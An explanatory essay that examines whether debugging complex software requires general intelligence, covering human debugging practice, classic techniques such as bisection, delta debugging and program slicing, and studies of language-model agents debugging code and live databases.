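# Is debugging complex software AI-complete?

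## The claim, and what debugging involves

Debugging means finding the cause of a fault in a program and fixing it. It is about as old as programming. Maurice Wilkes, who wrote programs for the early Cambridge computer EDSAC in 1949, later recalled realising that he would spend much of the rest of his life finding errors in his own code. Programs can now run to millions of lines spread over thousands of machines, and the people who write them still spend a good part of their effort on debugging.

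Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can write programs, so AI forecasters are interested in whether they can also debug them. Some hold that debugging complex code requires such a varied mix of exploration, reasoning and code analysis that only a system with general intelligence could do it well. If they are right, machines will not completely take over software engineering until artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived or is close. An AGI would be able to do most of the intellectual tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones.

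### The argument and where it comes from

The closest thing to a first written statement of the claim is a 2023 sentence by Steve Newman, an engineer who posts in forums as snewman and is best known for Writely, the web word processor that became Google Docs. Newman was arguing with a forecaster who thought AI might replace nearly all remote jobs within four years. He doubted it, and added that he wouldn't be surprised if debugging complex code turned out to be "AGI-complete". He offered this as a hunch to support the fairly modest conclusion that AI would probably not debug complex code well enough for everyday use by 2027. He declined to say the same of 2030. Nobody in the exchange explained why a task that needs a mix of abilities would need general intelligence, so the argument below is a reconstruction from Newman's sentence and other writing on debugging and automated coding.

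1. Debugging complex code requires exploration (running the program and gathering evidence), reasoning (getting from the evidence to a cause) and code analysis (working out from the program's text what it can do). A system that reliably fixed hard bugs while lacking one of these, say by reading code and never running it, would refute this premise.
2. It requires them together, because what turns up in one decides what to do next in another. The evidence against this would be a chain of narrow tools, each doing its own job and handing on a result, that debugged as well as a good engineer.
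3. A system that combines the three is close to generally intelligent. This fails if an AI system debugs complex programs at an expert's level and still can't do a great deal of other intellectual work that people manage.
4. So machines will not fully automate software engineering much before general intelligence arrives. Software companies that ran for years without engineers, while AI still fell short in most other desk jobs, would be the counterexample.

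The step to premise 4 also assumes that nobody can automate the engineering and skip the debugging. This probably holds for old systems that people depend on, but it is less likely to hold for new ones, where a machine that writes code easily might discard a faulty component and write another.

Newman had argued for something like the first two premises in Second Thoughts' *I'm a Senior Software Engineer*, an essay written when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest public model. He lists exploration and puzzle-solving among the abilities that language models lacked, along with memory, judgement, clarity of thought and a grasp of what other people know. He describes exploration as open-ended, with the engineer trying ideas, refining some and dropping others until a good result appears. A bug is a puzzle with one right answer, and the engineer has to rule out explanations until one is left, often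 going back to collect more data.

Newman also tried GPT-4 on a problem from Writely's early days, which was to find the changed part of a document quickly in the very slow web browsers of 2005. His own solution worked inwards from both ends of the document, compared long stretches of text at once, and located the difference by repeated halving. In a session with hints, GPT-4 came up with all three ideas but never combined them. In a session with almost no hints, it missed two of them. Every program it produced was wrong, too slow, or both. This is consistent with the idea that knowing the parts of a solution is different from being able to combine them, but the evidence is thin. It comes from two chats with a 2023 model that could not run its own code, so Newman had to run it and report the results.

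The other forecaster in the 2023 exchange, who worked at OpenAI, argued that models were poor at debugging complex code because nobody had trained them to do it. Newman replied that training data for this was scarce, because the internet is full of finished code but has very few records of a long investigation from start to finish. Both could be right about the facts. But if models lack only practice, debugging is a skill like many others, and premise 3 is much less convincing.

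Premise 4 also appears without the others. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a critic of inflated claims for AI, quotes an Ars Technica article on a Microsoft study of debugging by language models. The article's argument, which doesn't involve general intelligence, is that people who expect AI to replace most programmers within months should reconsider, because the models are weak at debugging and debugging takes up most of a developer's time.

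### What "AI-complete" means

Newman's "AGI-complete" is a variant of the older term "AI-complete." People informally call a task AI-complete when they think only a system with general intelligence could do it. *AI-Complete*, an entry by Alex_Altair and Costanza R on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, makes the stronger claim that solving an AI-complete problem is equivalent to creating AGI.

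The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" by analogy with "NP-complete", a term from the theory of how much work a computation takes. Some problems are hard to solve but have answers that are easy to check. Producing a timetable for a large school, for example, may take an enormous search, but anyone can quickly confirm that a finished one never puts a teacher in two rooms at once. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose answers a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can quickly translate every other NP problem into it. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would therefore provide a fast method for every problem in NP, but nobody has found one.

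Montalvo's analogy keeps the idea that solving one problem solves them all. Erik Mueller used the term in this sense in his 1987 doctoral thesis, one of the first texts to contain it, where he called daydreaming another AI-complete problem. The analogy does not extend to proofs. A mathematician shows that a problem is NP-complete by writing down a translation from a problem already known to be NP-complete, which others check. Nobody has written down a translation that turns a request for legal advice into a bug report. Formal definitions of AI-completeness exist, but as Alex_Altair and Costanza R note, people mostly use the term to convey what kind of difficulty a problem has.

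The label "AI-complete" has a mixed record as a forecast. Researchers used to apply it to machine translation, reasonably arguing that a translator has to understand what a text is about, but language models now translate routinely. Calling debugging AI-complete is therefore a judgement about how hard it is, and that judgement needs independent support.

### One bug from report to fix

Suppose a public library uses a program to fine readers for late books. One reader complains that it fined her for one day even though she returned her book on 1 March, the day it was due.

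The programmer first tries to reproduce the failure, which means making the visible misbehaviour happen again at will. He enters a loan with the same dates through the desk staff's screen, but no fine appears. He looks up the reader's record and sees that she returned the book at a self-service machine at three in the afternoon. He repeats the test through the machine, and the fine appears.

Next he localises the fault, or finds the part of the program that contains it. Four pieces of code handle a fine in turn. The first reads the two dates, the second works out how many days late the book is, the third multiplies that by the daily rate and the fourth prints the bill. He makes the program print the values that pass between them. The dates going into the second piece are right but the lateness coming out is 1, so he can ignore the third and fourth.

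Then he has to explain it. He reads the lateness code and finds that it treats the due date as midnight at the start of 1 March. A book returned at three that afternoon is therefore fifteen hours late, which the code rounds up to a full day. Staff at the desk enter a date without a time, so the program fills in midnight and the lateness comes to zero. This explains both the fine and the missing fine in his first test, which makes it much more useful than an explanation of the complaint alone.

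The better repair is to compare calendar dates and ignore the time of day. Subtracting one day from the result would satisfy the reader who complained, but it would also let off everyone who returns a book at the desk one day late. To verify the date comparison, he reruns the reader's case, then a desk return, then a book that really is late. He keeps all three as automatic tests so that a later change can't reintroduce the fault unnoticed.

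The root cause here, the defect whose correction removes the failure, was a couple of lines long. Finding it took some exploration (trying the desk and then the machine), some code analysis and one inference, with each step informing the next. It also required knowing that a book due on 1 March may be returned at any hour of that day, which the code doesn't state. That fact is part of the program's specification, the statement of what it is supposed to do. For small programs, people often remember the specification instead of writing it down.

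Textbook accounts divide the work in much the same way. *Debugging Part 1* (LaToza, 2025), a university lecture, lists reproducing the problem, finding the cause, investigating a fix, implementing it and testing it. In practice, people repeat and move between these steps. A chart in the lecture shows developers switching back and forth between investigating, editing, compiling and testing while working in their own code, which they had not looked at recently.

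### Wrong results, crashes and slow programs

The library's bug produced a wrong result. A program with this kind of bug runs to the end without any sign of trouble, so someone who knows the right answer has to notice the error. A crash is harder to miss and often easier to trace, because the system usually reports the line where the program stopped and the chain of calls that led there. The root cause may still be far from that line, for instance in earlier code that stored a bad value.

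A performance bug leaves a program's results correct but makes it too slow or too expensive to run. The threshold depends on what users will put up with and what the owner will pay. Newman's essay describes one such bug from his years at Google. His team switched on a new search feature for stored documents, and building the index took about six times the computing power they had planned for. They spent months on it. They would form a hypothesis, find that they had no data to test it, change the code to record more, wait a week or two for the change to reach the live servers, and learn that they had guessed wrong. The cause was a few hundred files out of hundreds of millions. These were files like a company sign-up sheet, shared with thousands of people who each edited it, and every edit forced the system to update thousands of separate indexes.

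Performance bugs matter here partly because the original wording was ambiguous. In the 2023 exchange, one forecaster worried that AI systems might fail at debugging "non-performant complex code". To most programmers "non-performant" means slow, but it can be read more loosely to mean code that doesn't work. The replies dropped the adjective and discussed debugging complex code in general, so the claim has a narrow version about slow programs and a broad version about any hard bug. The premises above set out the broad version. The narrow version is easier to defend, because an index like Newman's gives the investigator so little to start from.

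### How programmers debug, and how long it takes

Michael Perscheid and colleagues studied professional developers and ran an online survey. The developers had no training in debugging. They followed a simplified scientific method, forming a theory and testing it, and were good with ordinary debuggers, which pause a program so that its user can inspect it. They also regularly added print statements, as beginners do. Few knew of the tools researchers have built to locate faults automatically. The bugs they found hardest involved memory, flawed design, or several things happening at once.

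Bugs are often hard to debug because the symptom appears far from the root cause. This was the most common difficulty, with 15 instances, in a 1993 collection of programmers' debugging anecdotes by Marc Eisenstadt, which LaToza cites. The next most common, with 12, was that the usual tools didn't work, in some cases because the bug disappeared whenever the programmer turned on a debugger. Tangled code accounted for only 3. Anecdotes can't establish how common such bugs are, but these suggest that people can't solve the worst ones by reading the code alone, which gives some support to premise 1.

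Reasoning seems to matter a great deal too. In an experiment by Abdulaziz Alaboudi and LaToza, developers who had a correct hypothesis early on spent 30% less time on the fix and were more than five times as likely to succeed. Giving developers general hypotheses about what might be wrong made success more than sixteen times as likely. Supplying possible fault locations had no detectable benefit, and neither did years of industrial experience. Developers who guess right early may simply be better developers, but the effect of supplying hypotheses is less open to this objection. Developers can also locate a fault and still fix it incorrectly. In a controlled study led by Marcel Böhme of Monash University, professionals mostly agreed on where the faults were but went on to write incorrect fixes.

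LaToza's lecture also retells a case that he, Gina Venolia and Robert DeLine published in 2006. A developer reproduces a server error, attaches a debugger and guesses from the chain of calls which function is causing the error. His change doesn't work. He traces the bad values back through three objects into complicated code that he doesn't understand, and goes to ask a colleague where the data comes from. Another change fails. The two work out that the problem involves a new feature by a third developer, who is at lunch. After lunch, all three agree to change the design, and the third developer takes over the bug. The work involved exploration, reasoning and code analysis, but also knowing whom to ask and agreeing on whose code should change. Premise 1 therefore looks incomplete as a description of debugging, which if anything supports the view that debugging is hard to automate.

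Estimates of how much time debugging takes vary widely, partly because they are shares of different things. Perscheid and colleagues put it at 20% to 40% of developers' working time. The more common figure, half of programming time, is poorly supported, though people repeat it as settled fact. Its usual source is a 2013 project on what debugging tools could save, which MBA students at Cambridge's Judge Business School did for Undo, a company that sells such tools.

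A higher estimate also comes from Undo. In SE Radio's *Mark Williamson on AI-Assisted Debugging*, Williamson, the company's chief technology officer, says that only about 30% of developers' work is programming and that probably 80% of that is debugging. This is a vendor's estimate, and he cites no study for the 80%. He also defines debugging very broadly, as any attempt to find out what a program did and why, including work on performance problems and writing tests. Yet 80% of 30% is 24% of working time, which is within the range that Perscheid and colleagues report. If debugging took half of that 30% instead, it would take 15% of working time. None of these figures supports the claim, in the article Marcus quotes, that debugging occupies most of a developer's time.

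Premise 4 depends little on the exact share of time engineers spend debugging. If debugging took only a tenth of the working week but no machine could do it, companies would still need engineers. The share does affect how many they would need and how much of the rest of the job AI could take over in the meantime.

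## Exploring a running program for evidence

Newman's team spent months on their slow search index, largely because each look at it took a week or two. When looking takes that long, an investigator has to choose carefully what to look at next, and exploration in debugging consists mostly of making that choice.

*debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025) treats debugging by an agent as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting without seeing the whole situation. The agent is a language model that repeatedly runs a command, reads the output and picks its next step. The hidden state includes the project's files and the value of every variable at every moment of the run. An action, such as opening a file or printing a value, changes that state or reveals a little of it. The agent earns a reward of 1 if its rewritten code passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't.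 A good observation earns no reward by itself, so looking is only worthwhile if it leads to a better repair.

### Pausing, logging and replaying

A breakpoint pauses a program when it reaches a chosen line, so that the programmer can read its variables. A conditional breakpoint pauses it only if a condition is met, such as a fine being above zero. A watchpoint pauses it whenever a chosen variable changes. *ChatDBG* (Levin, van Kempen and colleagues, 2024) traces breakpoints to DDT, a debugger from 1961, and reports that debuggers had most of their modern features by 1979.

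A breakpoint pauses a program so that programmers can decide what to inspect next based on what they have just seen. Pausing is impractical on a server with thousands of users, so programmers there rely on logging, in which the program writes chosen values to a file as it runs. Someone has to choose those values beforehand (a profiler, which measures where a program spends its time, records a standard set). If the log lacks an important value, the programmer has to change the code and wait for the failure to happen again.

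Record-and-replay tools, such as Undo's, partly solve this problem. They save everything that could differ between runs, such as the user's input, clock readings and the order in which parallel parts of the program ran. The programmer can then repeat the run exactly and step backwards from a wrong value to the instruction that wrote it. But recording slows the program down, which can shift the timing enough to hide a bug that depends on it.

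### Halving the suspects

Most projects keep their history as a series of commits, each of which is a saved set of changes. Suppose the library's program worked in January and fails now, and that one of the 1,024 commits made in between introduced the fault. Testing the versions in order would take about 500 tests on average. Bisection tests the middle version first. If the version after the 512th commit fails, one of the first 512 commits introduced the fault; if it works, one of the last 512 did. Each test halves the number of commits that could be responsible, so ten tests narrow 1,024 commits down to one.

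A test with two outcomes can't be guaranteed to eliminate more than half the suspects. A test that separates a tenth of the suspects from the rest leaves 82% of them on average, because nine times out of ten the faulty one is in the larger group. An even split leaves 50%. Printing the values passing between the library program's four pieces of code was useful for the same reason, since checking the value between the second and third pieces ruled out two suspects at once.

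Possible causes are rarely equally likely, so a good test splits the probability evenly, even if it splits the number of causes unevenly. Suppose only six of the 1,024 commits touched the code for fines, and the programmer thinks there is a 50% chance that one of them caused the bug. Undoing those six and running the program again then splits the probability evenly. An uneven test that takes a second may still be better than an even one that takes a week.

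The same method works inside a single run. Ignatchenko and Ivanchykhin (2013), in *A Model for Debug Complexity*, describe stopping a program halfway, checking whether anything has gone wrong yet, and ruling out half of the run. This works if the program behaves identically every time. It reduces the number of stops, but each stop can require many checks. In their model, which they admit is crude, every variable affects the meaning of every other, so the programmer has to check all the combinations. Ten variables need about 1,000 checks at each stop. Splitting them into two separate groups of five, with two variables in each group visible from outside, cuts this to about 80. For any of these checks, the programmer has to know what a correct state looks like halfway through, which few specifications spell out.

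### A failure that comes and goes

Ten tests are enough only if a faulty version always fails. Suppose it fails in 10% of runs. One failing run still shows that a version is faulty, provided that it is the same failure, but one clean run is weak evidence that the version is good, because a faulty version passes 90% of the time. The chance that it passes *n* runs in a row is 0.9 to the power *n*, which is 5.2% for 28 runs and 4.7% for 29. The programmer therefore needs 29 clean runs to keep the chance of accepting a faulty commit below 5%.

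That risk applies at each of the search's ten steps. If she wrongly clears a faulty version, the search moves to the wrong half of the history and stays there. In the worst case, where all ten versions she tests contain the fault, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one is 38%. To keep the chance of error over the whole search near 5%, she has to keep it to about 0.5% at each step, which takes 51 clean runs per version. The search could then need as many as 510 runs, compared with ten for a failure that always appears.

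She might do better to make the failure more frequent. If the program fails in half of its runs under heavy load, she needs only eight clean runs instead of 51. But the bisection procedure has no step for discovering that load matters.

### Shrinking the failing input

Delta debugging, a method that the computer scientist Andreas Zeller developed around 2000, reduces a failing input to the parts needed to cause the failure. Suppose the library's nightly program crashes on a file of eight loans, but only when loans 3 and 6 are both present. The method first tries each half of the file. Neither half crashes the program, because each contains only one of the two loans. Simple halving would get no further, so the method divides the file into quarters and leaves out one quarter at a time. The program still crashes without loans 1 and 2, and without loans 7 and 8, so the method removes all four.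 It then leaves out single loans, which eliminates 4 and 5. Loans 3 and 6 remain, and removing either one stops the crash.

Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt tried the method on a web page that crashed the Mozilla browser and reduced its 896 lines to one. Removing any single piece of the reduced input stops the failure, though a smaller failing input may exist.

### Where judgement enters

Bisection and delta debugging require no understanding of the program. Given a test that distinguishes failing cases from working ones, a short script can do either. Git, the most widely used version control system, has a built-in command for bisection. If all exploration were this mechanical, it would give little reason to think debugging needs general intelligence. But supplying the test and deciding whether it is safe to run require judgement.

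Someone first has to decide what to measure. A script can detect a crash, but it can detect a wrong result, such as the library's fine, only if someone supplies the right answer. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can work out for themselves what counts as wrong. In each of its 200 tasks, an agent must find and fix a bug in a real web application without a bug report, which requires working out how people would use the application and what might go wrong for them. When given a detailed description of the bug instead, all five agents tested passed about 96% of the tasks, so they could nearly always make the repair once someone else had found the bug. But a description reveals what counts as wrong as well as where to look, so exploration isn't the only work it saves an agent.

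Reproducing the failure also takes judgement. The library's programmer ran his first test at the desk, and it did not reproduce the failure. If he had used it to bisect the history, every version would have passed.

The programmer also has to judge what she can safely disturb. On her own computer, she can pause the program or feed it bad data without hurting anyone. In production, the live system that customers use, a pause keeps people waiting and a repeated test might send the same bill twice. Even extra logging can slow a system that is already overloaded.

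### Giving language models a debugger

ChatDBG was an early attempt to let a language model do some of this exploration. Levin and colleagues connected GPT-4 to ordinary debuggers. When a program failed, the programmer could ask a question, and the model could run debugger commands before answering. In one example, a student's program should have calculated five statistics from repeated samples of coloured marbles, but it failed a check on the number of statistics. GPT-4 printed the number of results, which was 150, and then looked up the functions that had produced them. One function was supposed to return the proportion of blue marbles in a sample but returned the whole sample instead.

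Levin and colleagues tested the system on 22 faulty student programs, with ten runs of each. When the user asked only "why?", GPT-4 explained and fixed the bug in 57% of runs, nearly twice its rate when it had a detailed crash report but no debugger. A question about the particular failure raised this to 67%, and a standard follow-up asking the model to continue its explanation and provide a fix raised it to 85%. The follow-up contained no information about the bug, so some of the first answers probably failed because the model stopped too soon. It is also hard to separate the benefit of the debugger from the benefit of reading code. About two thirds of the programs were notebooks, which people run in separate pieces, and GPT-4 rarely benefited from the debugger on these unless it also had a command that fetched the relevant earlier code.

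It did worse on eight crashes in real C and C++ programs. Only 36% of its fixes dealt with the root cause. Another 55% dealt with the immediate cause, for example by silently cutting off an overlong input that the program should have rejected.

Yuan and colleagues at Microsoft Research and two Canadian institutions gave nine models a similar opportunity with Debug-gym, released in 2025. At each step an agent could rewrite code or investigate further, in some versions with pdb, Python's standard debugger. In a demonstration, a program crashes because it tries to read a column called "Price" from a table of data. The agent pauses the program, prints the column names, finds that the right one is "prix", and corrects the code. The name was in a file that the program downloaded, so the agent could not have learned it by reading the program.

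Microsoft Research's *Debug-gym* (2025), the post announcing the study behind the article that Marcus quotes, reports results on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues from real Python projects. Even with the debugger, the agent rarely solved more than half of them. Microsoft Research blamed a shortage of training data that records sequences of decisions, which is close to what Newman had said in 2023. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) says that the debugger lowered the repair rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in the Microsoft study but raised those of o1-preview, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which work through a problem at length before answering. All of these models are now old.

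Newer agents seldom use a debugger when it is optional. Daxerer and colleagues put 610 single-line faults into short Python programs and asked three recent models, OpenAI's Sol 6.1 and Luna 6 and the open-weight Qwen 3.8, to find them. With just the source code and a description of the problem, the models located between 98.2% and 99.9% of the faults. Rewriting the programs to look unfamiliar without changing their behaviour lowered this only slightly, to between 96.7% and 99.9%. On the rewritten programs, telling the models to gather evidence by running the code removed just over 60% of the remaining errors for Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8, but all three models then processed 15 to 27 times as much text. When the tools were optional, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 kept most of this improvement, although the agents used the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs. Sol 6.1 and Qwen 3.8 nearly always wrote a small script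 to try the program on inputs of their own, while Luna 6 usually answered without running anything.

An AI system hardly needs to explore programs like these. That doesn't refute premise 1, which is about complex code. Half of the original programs had fewer than about a dozen lines, and each had a precise description and exactly one fault.

Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026), in *Pdb or Not to Be*, tested agents on larger projects, using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, another collection of real Python issues. They compared an agent with a shell, or command line, where it could run any command, to one with pdb instead. They used two open-weight models and ran every combination three times.

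| Tools | Nemotron-3-Ultra | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Debugger in place of shell | 49.6% | 40.3% |
| Shell and debugger | 58.1% | 57.9% |

The debugger added almost nothing to the shell. Magnuson and colleagues found that two attempts with the shell solved more tasks than one attempt with each tool, so the problems that only the debugger agent solved in a single run were mostly due to chance. In early trials, the agents with the debugger often edited files repeatedly without ever inspecting the program, so the researchers locked the editing tool until the agent had run at least one debugger command. That is poor exploration, though it may reflect the models' training. The tasks were also fairly favourable to both agents. Each task came with its failing tests, so the agents didn't have to work out how to reproduce the bug, and only 22 of the 500 official fixes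 touched three or more files.

Another possible explanation is that debuggers suit people better than they suit language models. Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis*, call for debuggers that return high-level summaries of what a program is doing. Daxerer and colleagues cite InspectCoder, which puts a layer of software between the agent and pdb to track the program's state. Without that layer, InspectCoder's repair rate fell from 67.9% to 25.7%. Poor results with an ordinary debugger are therefore weak evidence that a model can't explore a running program.

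### Debugging a live database

In all of these experiments, the agents could run the faulty program at any time. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) describes an agent that could not. As part of his job at a large technology company, Pinto directed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, as it worked on eight database incidents over ten days in a system that sends the company's marketing messages. He later reconstructed what had happened from the agent's transcripts, the commits and the records of each release.

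The study is subtitled "Access More Than Reasoning", and Pinto uses "access" to mean being able to see and query the production system. The agent could read any of the roughly 406,000 lines of code and run tests against a local database. In production, it could search some of the logs, but others were behind a login. It could write database queries, but a person had to run them. It had no live view of locks, which the database uses to make one operation wait for another, and a lock could disappear before anyone ran the query. When two operations each waited for the other, the end of the error report was cut off before it reached the agent, so the agent never learned which other operation was involved. The complete report was in the database server's log, which the agent couldn't open.

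Five of the incidents depended on several things happening at once in production. In all five, the agent settled on a cause and later had to withdraw it. Pinto found that the agent lacked access it needed in each of the five, and that it also made a reasoning error in four of them. The agent had all the access it needed for the remaining three incidents.

In one of the mixed cases, messages were going out too slowly, and the agent considered six wrong explanations. It first suspected the checks before each message, until a measurement showed they took 0.34 seconds for 100 rows. The real cause was a setting that allowed only five groups of retries at a time. The agent could have read this setting in the project's files from the start, but it needed live figures to see that the system was hitting the limit.

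Pinto can't say what full access would have changed, because the agent was never given it and had only partial substitutes. During one incident, the agent had to write a small monitoring program, which went live as a new release, to see the current locks. People also ran 28 queries for it, 25 of them during a single incident in which one process was deleting rows that another was about to update. Otherwise, the agent could test an idea only by releasing a fix and watching what happened, and each release took about twelve minutes.

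The subtitle overstates the evidence. Access gaps appear in five incidents and reasoning errors in four, and one of the access gaps is debatable. In that incident, the agent had been looking at a test system instead of production. Pinto counts this as missing information about its surroundings, but it could just as easily count as carelessness. Pinto did all the classifying himself. An open-weight model from DeepSeek handled about 79% of the model calls and the stronger Claude Opus about 17%, so a better model might have avoided some of the mistakes. Pinto suggests replaying the same incidents with and without the missing access, using the same model each time, which would be a much better test.

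Even so, a generally intelligent system with the same permissions would also have been missing half of the error report, and would have had to guess or ask for more. Companies could remove some of these obstacles without any advance in AI, for instance by recording every lock and giving agents a safe, read-only way to query the live database. In these incidents, however, a person who understood concurrent systems had to recognise the false starts, ask for the right evidence and check that each fix had worked.

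## Analysing the program's text

The agent in Pinto's database incidents often couldn't see what the live system was doing, but it could always read the code. Reading code has an advantage over running it, because a run shows only what the program did with one set of inputs, while the text determines what it will do with every input. Programmers were building tools to extract this information decades before language models could read code, and those tools show that much of the analysis needs no intelligence.

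### Dependence and slicing

Here is a simplified version of the library's program for fines.

```
 1  due = read_due_date()
 2  returned = read_return_time()
 3  rate = read_daily_rate()
 4  name = read_reader_name()
 5  days = 0
 6  if returned > due:
 7      days = round_up(returned - due)
 8  fine = days * rate
 9  print(name)
10  print(fine)
```

A line is data-dependent on another if it uses a value that the other may have set. Line 8 uses the number of days late, which comes from line 7 if the book was late and from line 5 if it wasn't, so it is data-dependent on both. A line is control-dependent on another if the other determines whether it runs. Line 7 is control-dependent on line 6.

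Program slicing, which the computer scientist Mark Weiser introduced around 1980, follows these links backwards from a chosen value and keeps only the statements that can affect it. Suppose the number of days is wrong when the program reaches line 8. That number comes from lines 5 and 7. Line 7 uses the dates from lines 1 and 2, and whether it runs depends on line 6, which uses the same dates. The slice is lines 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7, so the programmer can ignore the other half of the program. A tool needs no knowledge of what a library is to compute this slice. But someone had to run the program to learn that the number of days was wrong by line 8. Otherwise, the programmer would have had to slice on the fine, which adds lines 3 and 8.

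A slicer has to keep every line that might matter. If a program chooses which function to call while it is running, the slicer has to follow every function it might choose, so slices of large programs tend to be large too. Even if slicing removed 90% of a 53-million-line program, more than five million lines would remain. A slice also contains only code that is already in the program, so when the bug is a missing check, the slice can't include the missing line.

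### A debugging assistant from 1989

*Dependency-Directed Localization of Software Bugs* (Kuper, 1989) described an early attempt at a debugging tool based on dependences, a system built at MIT called DEBUSSI ("Debugging Assistant"). It represented a program as a graph of operations linked by the flow of data and control, and started its analysis when the program's behaviour contradicted its specification.

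In one of Kuper's examples, a function should put job 15 back into a queue that contains jobs 15 and 18, but it returns a queue containing only job 15. The function first checks whether the queue is empty. If so, it makes a new queue with the job in it; if not, it deletes the job from the old queue and adds it again. DEBUSSI follows the dependences back from the wrong result and identifies the check, the deletion and the addition as suspects.

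DEBUSSI then tests whether the check could be at fault by working out what would have happened if it had gone the other way. The function would have made a new queue containing only job 15, which is the same wrong answer, so DEBUSSI drops the check from its list. Next it shows the user that the deletion function received jobs 15 and 18 and returned nothing, and asks whether that was right. A user who knows that deleting job 15 should leave job 18 can say no. DEBUSSI can then examine the parts of the deletion function in the same way.

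DEBUSSI chose its questions by rules of thumb, one of which was to halve the number of suspects, as bisection does. It got the answers about what the program should do from a specification or from the user. It therefore automated much of the code analysis but, like bisection and delta debugging, left a person to judge what behaviour was correct. The system was a prototype with severe restrictions. It handled only programs without side effects, in which a function can affect the rest of the program only through the value it returns, and Kuper translated the source code into graphs by hand.

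Kuper thought that debugging unfamiliar code used much the same techniques as troubleshooting hardware and diagnosing illness. If so, the reasoning is fairly general, but in 1989 he was able to write much of it down as a procedure.

### Adding test results to the text

Spectrum-based fault localisation needs even less understanding of a program. It records which statements each test runs and looks for statements that failing tests run and passing tests mostly don't. The records come from running the program, but the method uses them only to mark up the text. One widely used formula is named after Akira Ochiai, a Japanese zoologist who used it in a study of fish:

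score = *ef* / √((*ef* + *nf*) × (*ef* + *ep*))

For a given statement, *ef* is the number of failing tests that run it, *nf* the number of failing tests that don't, and *ep* the number of passing tests that run it. If all four failing tests run a statement and no passing test does, its score is 4 / √(4 × 4) = 1, the maximum. If 12 passing tests also run it, the score is 4 / √(4 × 16) = 0.5.

The formula multiplies the proportion of failing tests that run a statement by the proportion of tests running it that fail, then takes the square root. A statement needs both proportions to be high to score well. If all 16 tests run a statement and four of them fail, the proportions are 100% and 25%, and the statement scores 0.5. A statement that only two of the four failing tests run, and no passing tests run, scores 0.71 and so ranks higher.

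Suppose the library program has three tests. A machine return on the due date fails, while desk returns on the due date and a day late both pass. Line 7 runs in the failing test and one passing test, so it scores 0.71. Every other line runs in all three tests and scores 0.58. The method correctly ranks line 7 first, but it doesn't single out line 6, whose comparison also needs correcting.

Now suppose there are only two tests, both for books a day late. The desk return passes, but the machine return at three in the afternoon fails because the program counts 39 hours and rounds them up to two days. Both tests run every line, so all ten lines score 0.71 and the ranking doesn't help locate the bug. The two runs differ in the values of their variables, which the method doesn't record.

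*SemLoc* (2026) describes a system that uses those values. A language model writes conditions that should hold at particular points in the program, and the system turns them into checks that run with the tests. For the library, a condition might be that the number of days late equals the difference between two calendar dates. Across 809 real bugs, violations of such conditions separated failing tests from passing ones where the record of executed statements did not. The tests confirmed about two thirds of the system's first answers, and 93.6% of the confirmed answers were right. But the system did not rank the right location first significantly more often than a language model given the same information. The conditions mainly helped identify which of the model's guesses could be trusted.

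### What no analyser can do

Some questions about programs have no general solution. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input.

To see why, suppose a checker always gave correct results. Someone could use it to write a contrary program, which takes the text of any program and uses the checker to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. The contrary program runs forever if the result is yes and stops if the result is no. When it is given its own text, it therefore runs forever if the checker's result is that it will stop, and stops if the result is that it won't. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

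Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to nearly every question about what programs compute. The question must concern a program's behaviour, not its wording, and the answer must be yes for some programs and no for others. For example, no procedure can determine for every program whether it ever fines a reader for a book returned on its due date. The theorem doesn't cover whether a program has more than a hundred lines, which is a question about wording and easy to answer. It covers only which outputs go with which inputs, so it doesn't apply directly to questions about a program's speed, although similar proofs exist for running time.

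These results rule out a procedure that accepts any program, always finishes, and is always right, but they don't make any particular program hard to analyse. Anyone who reads the library's ten lines of code carefully can see that they sometimes fine a reader for a book returned on its due date. The results also apply to every mechanical procedure, however clever, so on their own they give little reason to think general intelligence would help.

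Practical tools give up at least one of the three requirements. Some accept only programs written in a restricted way and reject others that would have worked. Some stop without an answer after a time limit, and others raise false alarms. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that found users ignore Coverity, a commercial bug-finding tool, once more than 30% of its warnings are false.

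Language models also do fairly well on undecidable questions. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, gave models 2,328 C programs from a 2025 competition for verification tools and asked whether each would stop on all inputs. The competition's scoring gives two points for a correct claim that a program always stops and deducts 32 for an incorrect one. To reduce the risk of incorrect claims, the researchers collected ten answers from a model for each program and recorded "unknown" unless all the definite answers agreed. With this method, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third in the competition, behind PROTON, a specialised tool.

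When a model claimed that a program could run forever, it also had to describe the endless loop in a form that another program could check. About 41% of the correct claims from the two best models came with a valid description. Results also got worse as programs got longer. The competition's programs are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The results still suggest that models can often recognise what code will do without being able to prove it. The lack of proof matters less for debugging than for verification, because a programmer can test an unproved guess by running the program.

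### Wolfram's argument from irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram argues in *Towards a Theory of Bugs* that undecidability is a practical problem even for very simple programs. His argument relies on what he calls computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to carry out roughly all of its steps.

Wolfram's examples are Turing machines, which are minimal computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a small table of rules. One machine with three internal states adds 1 correctly to small numbers but turns 7 into 9. Another is correct for every number up to 14 but turns 15 into 20. A four-state machine is correct up to 62 but turns 63 into 72, so testing it on the first 60 inputs would have revealed no error. Wolfram found these machines by searching through enormous numbers of possible ones, and nobody planted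 the errors.

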